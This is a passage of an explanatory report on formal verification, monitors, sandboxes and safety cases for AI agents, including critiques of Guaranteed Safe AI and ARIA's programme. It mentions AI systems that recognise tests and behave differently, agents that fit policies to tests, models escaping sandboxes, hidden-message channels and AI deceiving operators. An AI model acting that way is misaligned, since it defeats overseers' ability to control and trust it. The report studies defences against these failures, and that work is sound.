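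Permission to edit a file can also affect other people's work. In GitLab, an agent runs with the identity of the person who starts it, but its settings come from a file in the project. GitLab warns that anyone who can edit this file can influence what runs when a colleague starts an agent. A proof that the agent obeys these settings gives that colleague little protection if the wrong person wrote them.

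### Turning written rules into logic

Companies already have rules for their staff in ordinary language, but these have to be translated into formal ones before a monitor can apply them. In a design Oracle describes, an AI model takes a rule such as "Do not delete production resources without an approved change request" and proposes a formal version using an agreed vocabulary. A conventional program then checks its syntax and types, and a person approves it.

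Two translations of this rule might look equally reasonable. Let $P(r)$ mean that resource $r$ is in production, $A(c)$ that change request $c$ has approval, and $F(c,r)$ that $c$ is for $r$. The translation could be either of these:

$$\text{delete}(r) \land P(r) \implies \exists c\; A(c)$$

$$\text{delete}(r) \land P(r) \implies \exists c\; \bigl(A(c) \land F(c,r)\bigr)$$

Under the first version, one approved request anywhere in the company permits deleting everything in production. Both versions have valid syntax and types, and neither contradicts itself, so a person has to notice the difference, perhaps by considering an agent that has an approved request for one server and tries to delete another.

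The facts can also be wrong. If a production server has lost its "production" tag, $P(r)$ is false and even the better rule lets an agent delete it. Oracle acknowledges that the method depends on complete policies and accurate facts. A rule that required a "test" tag for any deletion without a change request would protect an untagged server, but not one mistakenly tagged "test".

AWS sells a related service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests an AI model's statements instead of its actions. A company uploads a document, such as its leave policy, and an AI model turns it into variables and logical rules for a person to review. When a chatbot later answers a question, AI models translate the question and answer into the same variables, and a solver checks them against the rules. AWS advertises "up to 99%" verification accuracy. The solver's reasoning is exact, so the remaining errors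 come largely from translation. The service can compare several translations and flag a disagreement, but the models may all misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. If a chatbot gave 10,000 answers a day, the service would misjudge about 100 of them even at 99% accuracy.

AI models increasingly write the formal policies too. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), which introduces formal verification for a language used to write policy conditions, warns that an agent may fit a policy to the existing tests and still fail on real requests, and recommends adding proofs to the tests. But someone still has to supply the property to prove. If the agent that wrote the policy also writes the property, it may make the same mistake in both. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the code from the step that wrote their safety property.

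### Checking the specification and its assumptions

Several methods can find these errors before an agent does, and each of them misses some. A vacuity check looks for a property that is true only because it never applies to anything, as happened with the empty tool-call list in PocketFlow. Chapar had a similar fault. One of its example programs was supposed to check that anyone who could see the post "Uploaded" could also see the photo. Because of a mistake, it tested whether the post was empty, at a point where the program already knew that the post said "Uploaded". The check could fail only if

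$$\text{post} = \text{“Uploaded”} \;\land\; \text{post} = \text{“”}$$

A solver can quickly show that this is impossible, whatever the servers do. But a vacuity check would not detect the problem with negative payments, because the payment limit applies to many ordinary requests.

Mutating a program, or deliberately damaging it, can reveal gaps in its specification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables parts of a program by changing a condition, preventing an update or removing a statement, then runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still verifies, the specification may not require what the disabled part did. This method exposes IronFleet's gap over repeated requests. Some changes are harmless, though, so a person has to judge each one that passes. Mutation also can't reveal a check that nobody wrote. For example, the faulty payment program has no test for negative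 amounts that the tool could disable.

Concrete examples work better there. An owner can list requests with the answers they expect, such as "refuse $\text{pay}(-400)$", and run them against the policy, but only if someone thinks of negative amounts. It may be easier to state another property that should follow from the specification, such as "no single payment exceeds 500", and use a solver to search for a counterexample. The solver would find the payment of 900 after the negative one. But the owner still has to think of a property that the faulty specification violates.

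A proof's assumptions about the outside world need to be tested against it. Fonseca and colleagues' toolkit duplicates and reorders messages and makes disk operations fail, then checks whether the connecting code still does what the proof assumes. The toolkit, the mutation tool and other tests together detected 13 of the 16 bugs. They missed Chapar's faulty check, the crash in Verdi's verified function and one of the bugs in the verification tools. The researchers built the toolkit after finding these bugs, so it would probably detect a smaller share of the bugs in other systems.

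A system fails closed if it stops when a protection is missing. GitLab's option to refuse to run without a sandbox does this, and so does a monitor that blocks payments when it can't read its running total. Failing closed limits the damage from faults the system can detect, but each of those faults then interrupts work. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes a day in June when agents in projects with the default settings couldn't start if the sandbox was on, because a recent change had made the default configuration incompatible with it. Interruptions like this pressure administrators to turn the protection off.

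Stopping can be expensive for AI developers too. After the July incident, OpenAI paused work that involved running code or using tools with internet access, and by August many projects were still waiting for secure environments. Help Net Security reports that the stricter standards caused significant costs and delays for OpenAI's research.

### Safety cases

A company can combine proofs, test results and operating rules in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

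In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the outcomes developers want.) OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

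OpenAI's proposal, which does not apply to deployment, covers containment, alignment training and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it recommends using versions of the model from the training run itself to repeatedly attack the sandboxes, the infrastructure that hosts them and every service the model could touch. These attacks can find holes that a formal model omits but, as with Anderson's tiger teams, a failed attack doesn't show that no hole exists.

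A proof could supply part of the containment argument, which would also need evidence that the proof's assumptions hold. For the payment limit, someone would have to show that the bank executes each request once, that no other program holds the bank key, that the monitor is running and that nobody can edit its total. If each of these four assumptions had a 1 per cent chance of being false, and the proof relied on nothing else, the chance of the limit failing would be at most 4 per cent, whether or not the faults were related. Few owners could justify a figure like 1 per cent, though, and the calculation would leave out any assumption that nobody had listed.

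People outside the training team may be more likely to notice a missing assumption. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 卜 reports that under OpenAI's proposal, another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case. The training team must respond, and any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the training run. These reviewers all work for the company that wants the run to continue, although auditors would get enough access to check the claims.

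In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. It also concluded from the July incident that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now combines sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers, and trains frontier models without live internet access. Extra layers help less if they share an assumption. For example, a single kernel bug may cause two sandboxes on the same Linux kernel to fail.

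The September proposal also calls for a plan to pause every affected training run when a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case. A written list of assumptions makes it easier to decide whether to pause. For example, a flaw in a hypervisor undermines any argument that relies on it for isolation, even if the proof still checks.

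## Can guarantees reach effects in the physical and social world?

Suppose the office assistant emails the company's accountant to say that a supplier has changed its bank details. The monitor allows the message because the accountant is in the directory. But the new details came from a forged invoice, and the accountant logs in to the bank and pays 20,000 to a fraudster. The proofs about the assistant still hold, since it wrote only to a permitted address and its own payments stayed below 500.

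A verifier can prove that the message was permitted using only the message and the policy, but proving that reading it does no harm also requires a description of the accountant, including what he believes and what he checks before he pays. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes specifications about a system's outputs from those about outcomes. An outcome specification needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.

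### The case for wider guarantees

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) observe that an AI system's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. People could therefore use an AI model without understanding how it works, as long as they required it to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe. A simple program, which Omohundro calls a gatekeeper, would check the proof before the action is taken. Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence.

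In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says such proofs should show that the harm is impossible under the laws of physics, because no AI system can break those laws, however clever it is. But in a passage that Downes quotes, he and Omohundro would start with the easier problems of secure computers, privacy and critical infrastructure before turning to requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct".

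Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both men, describe a broader family of approaches called Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three components:

- a world model
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces evidence that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model

They argue for it on the grounds that testing can't give enough confidence. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

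They grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The right-hand column applies their scale to a car's brakes:

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | The car learns to brake from recorded drives |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A neural network predicts where the car will stop |
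| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | An AI system proposes equations for grip, and engineers check that it takes the textbook ones seriously |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Engineers approve every equation |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify physical laws | A proof derives the braking equation from the physics of tyres and roads |
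| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The program never commands full throttle and full braking together |

Specifications have a similar scale, from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a complete account of everything people might want). The limit on the office assistant's payments would be at level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties. A rule in ordinary language that an AI model interprets is at level 2.

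### A proof about brakes

If a car travels at speed $v$ and its brakes slow it at a constant rate $b$, it stops after a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and decelerating at 5 m/s² takes 40 metres to stop. If it starts braking 40 metres from a stationary lorry, it stops just in time.

Rain then halves the grip, so the car slows at 2.5 m/s² and needs 80 metres to stop. After 40 metres it hits the lorry at $\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 2.5 \times 40}$, or about 14 m/s. The proof that 40 metres is enough contains no mistake, but it holds only on a dry road.

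An engineer can instead assume only that the deceleration is at least 2.5 m/s². The new proof covers both roads without anyone needing to know the exact grip, but the car must leave an 80-metre gap or slow to 14 m/s. On ice, where the deceleration might be 1 m/s², the car would need 200 metres to stop. With no grip it couldn't brake, so a proof that covered that case would hold only if the car stayed parked.

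A shield uses a world model like this to restrict an AI controller while it runs. Suppose the controller chooses every half second whether to keep its speed or brake, and let $g$ be the distance to the lorry. The shield maintains the invariant $g \ge v^2/2b$, meaning that the car can still stop. It lets the car keep its speed for another half second only if

$$g - 0.5v \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 20 metres per second on the dry road, the gap must be at least 50 metres. Otherwise the shield brakes. Braking preserves the invariant because each metre travelled reduces both the gap and the remaining stopping distance by one metre. The car therefore never hits the lorry, whatever the controller commands, as long as the lorry stays still, the sensors measure the gap correctly and the grip is at least as good as assumed.

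In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues presented a general way to build shields for systems that learn by trial and error. A shield blocks or replaces any action that would break a given specification. Its guarantee depends on a simplified model of the environment that includes everything the real environment might do.

The neural-network verifiers discussed earlier check that collision-avoidance advice obeys stated rules, which doesn't show that following it keeps aircraft apart. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues studied that question for ACAS X, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend. They proved which advice prevents two aircraft from coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The proof assumes that the aircraft don't turn and that the pilot follows the advice with at least a stated acceleration, so it doesn't cover a pilot who ignores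 the advice. When they compared the theorem with an early version of the real system, they found cases to investigate where the two disagreed.

### Dickson's five limitations

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that strong guarantees of this kind are not achievable in the near term. He expects proofs only about rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its software would not fail through internal bugs, but they had no proof that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

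Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, agrees that every world model is imperfect but answers that a model can be true without being exact, just as "the deceleration is at least 2.5" is true on both roads. In a comment on her post, Omohundro adds that engineers already design things so that simple models apply. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that strongly guarantee how a chip will behave. This works well for chips because the manufacturer controls the factory, but nobody controls a public road to the same degree.

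Dickson's second limitation is that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model. He argues that proving a DNA sequence is harmless would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

One reader of Dickson's post objected that he had attacked a much larger claim than the proposals make. These include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is a narrower property than the harmlessness of any given sequence. Omohundro similarly says that he and Tegmark had in mind a machine proven to make only sequences on a list that a safety board had approved. This property of the machine is much easier to prove than the harmlessness of a sequence, but the board still has to decide which sequences are safe.

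Ammann defends a more ambitious check that would compare each protein a virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. She accepts that the check would also reject some useful gene therapies. It would miss sequences that cause harm without entering a human cell, such as those that code for a toxin, so it can't establish that DNA is harmless in general.

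His third limitation is that even a perfect model of the body would need detailed measurements of a particular person to start from, and a map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Ammann replies that a bound often needs much less data. For example, a mass $m$ on a frictionless spring of stiffness $k$ has constant total energy $E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$, so its displacement $x$ can never exceed $\sqrt{2E/k}$. Anyone who knows an upper limit on the energy can bound the motion forever without knowing where the mass started. Nobody has found a comparable rule for bounding what a person will do after reading an email.

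Dickson also expects AI to help too late. He accepts that AI may soon find proofs, but thinks that building the models and specifications would take superintelligence, by which time the danger would have arrived. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and look for counterexamples, much as they already help programmers, while people audit the results. The proofs of xv6 and other real software in 2026 support her optimism about proof-writing, but they are weaker evidence about modelling the physical world, because a road has no precise written description like the one a processor has.

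Finally, Dickson doubts that outsiders could check such guarantees. A buyer can check the proof about a DNA synthesiser but can't easily tell whether the machine matches it, so Dickson expects that continuous physical inspections would be needed. Ammann would use cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system, and would also use tamper-resistant hardware. She acknowledges that people would still have to trust the hardware, and the theft of Intel's attestation keys showed that this is a weak point.

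### Hatfield-Dodds's objections

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other safety methods, but argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that its advocates claim too much. Ammann and Omohundro largely accept his point that large networks are too big to verify, and would check an AI model's proposed actions instead.

He also argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches a partly unknown world. He would rather people spent the time listing specific threats and asking whether each one is a real concern. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is an advantage because an auditor can question a written assumption about grip, though the assumption may still be false.

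Finally, he objects to the hope that AI could remain a tool that designs verified software and never acts by itself. He expects explicit software to perform worse than machine learning at many tasks. He also thinks the arrangement is unstable, because a user can ask the tool for the best next action, carry it out automatically and repeat. Omohundro proposes putting gatekeepers around the infrastructure that such an agent would try to use. He admits that this becomes harder if small AI models that run on phones can cause serious harm, since governments could regulate large data centres more easily than phones.

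Omohundro also thinks Hatfield-Dodds has the argument backwards, because a complex system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe and powerful AI will find its flaws. That is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that anyone can produce them for the systems that matter most.

### What the disagreement comes down to

Both sides accept that world models are simplifications. They disagree about whether a model can be broad enough to be true and still precise enough to prove anything useful. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that this is feasible "risible" and the programme "vaporware", and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that it was too early to call it vaporware, since the main papers were less than two years old and funded projects were under way.

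Whether guarantees can reach physical and social effects probably depends on what is being modelled. For brakes, a lower limit on grip allows a useful proof. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. If that set includes an accountant who pays without checking, no message about bank details can pass, and excluding him makes the proof depend on a claim about how accountants behave. Ammann concedes that Guaranteed Safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individuals do. She recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

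Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But such a system only has to predict the results of one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan it might approve. The system's model may also be impossible for people to audit.

Ammann also proposes limiting how an AI system can affect its readers by requiring it to prove that its answer is the only correct one. The system can then choose only whether to give the answer or decline. That choice carries one bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. The method suits a sum or a uniquely defined schedule, but not an email, which has no single correct version. One commenter asked how much economically valuable work would qualify, and another raised the problem of timing channels.

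The sides also disagree about whether the proposals promise a failure rate of zero. Dickson thinks they do, and would find them much more reasonable if they aimed at rough failure rates. That is a fair reading of Tegmark's talk, but Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow an upper bound on the probability of harm, or even an estimate that approaches such a bound as the computation continues. Ammann says that Guaranteed Safe AI does not promise "100% safety", although the name suggests that it does, as one commenter complained.

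A probability bound can also weaken quickly as steps accumulate, as it did for long conversations. If a world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues' guarantee for $n$ steps is $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For a controller that acts ten times a second, with an $\epsilon$ of one in 10,000, the guarantee is 99 per cent over ten seconds but only 3 per cent over an hour. The real risk may be much lower than this bound implies.

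In response, Ammann proposes verifying short periods and keeping a simpler backup controller ready. The verifier then has to show only that the system will remain in a state from which the backup can recover, as the shield did for the car. A monitor can also switch to the backup if observations stop matching the world model. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if there were a guarantee. That seems too strong, because the guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and the monitor checks whether they are met.

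However, the monitor has to detect danger in time. If it detects the wet road only when the car brakes 40 metres from the lorry, switching controllers won't help. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that predicting well is not enough for this. A model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but an engineer also needs to know how worsening visibility would affect this particular car, and at what point it should no longer drive. The backup must also be safe, and stopping, which often works for a car, isn't possible for an aircraft in flight.

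Perhaps the most important disagreement is over whether properties of individual machines cover the harms that matter. HACMS, a US defence research programme, provided good evidence that such properties are valuable. In its tests, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But a proof that a helicopter's software resists attack covers only that software. To prove that an AI agent's network traffic will never damage anyone else's computer, a verifier would need a model of every computer the traffic might reach, including its undiscovered bugs.

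Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann's best answer is that many narrow guarantees could together reduce the risk. Secure power grids, water supplies and DNA synthesisers would leave a hostile AI system or person with fewer ways to cause a catastrophe, though they would not stop an AI system from deceiving the people who run them.

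### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple designed the programme in early 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas behind a verified gatekeeper. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind such a gatekeeper.

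In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to train specialised AI models, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than he expected, so he saw much less value in funding this work. He suggested a formally verified firewall as the next demonstration, to protect connections that now run over the public internet between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

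In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann, now its director, gives a second reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. It has moved the £18 million meant for training AI models into open-source tools that help AI agents and people write models, specifications and proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and control of physical systems is to follow as the tools mature.

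The thesis describes what the tools should do, but does not report a finished toolkit or a physical system with the kind of guarantee the programme originally aimed to demonstrate. ARIA has also announced £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove properties of widely used software and hardware. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

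The stated reasons for the change do not include guarantees about the physical world proving impossible. But the programme now begins with software security, where Hatfield-Dodds already expects formal verification to be useful, and ends in late 2027. That leaves little time to test the claims about physical systems that he and Dickson dispute.
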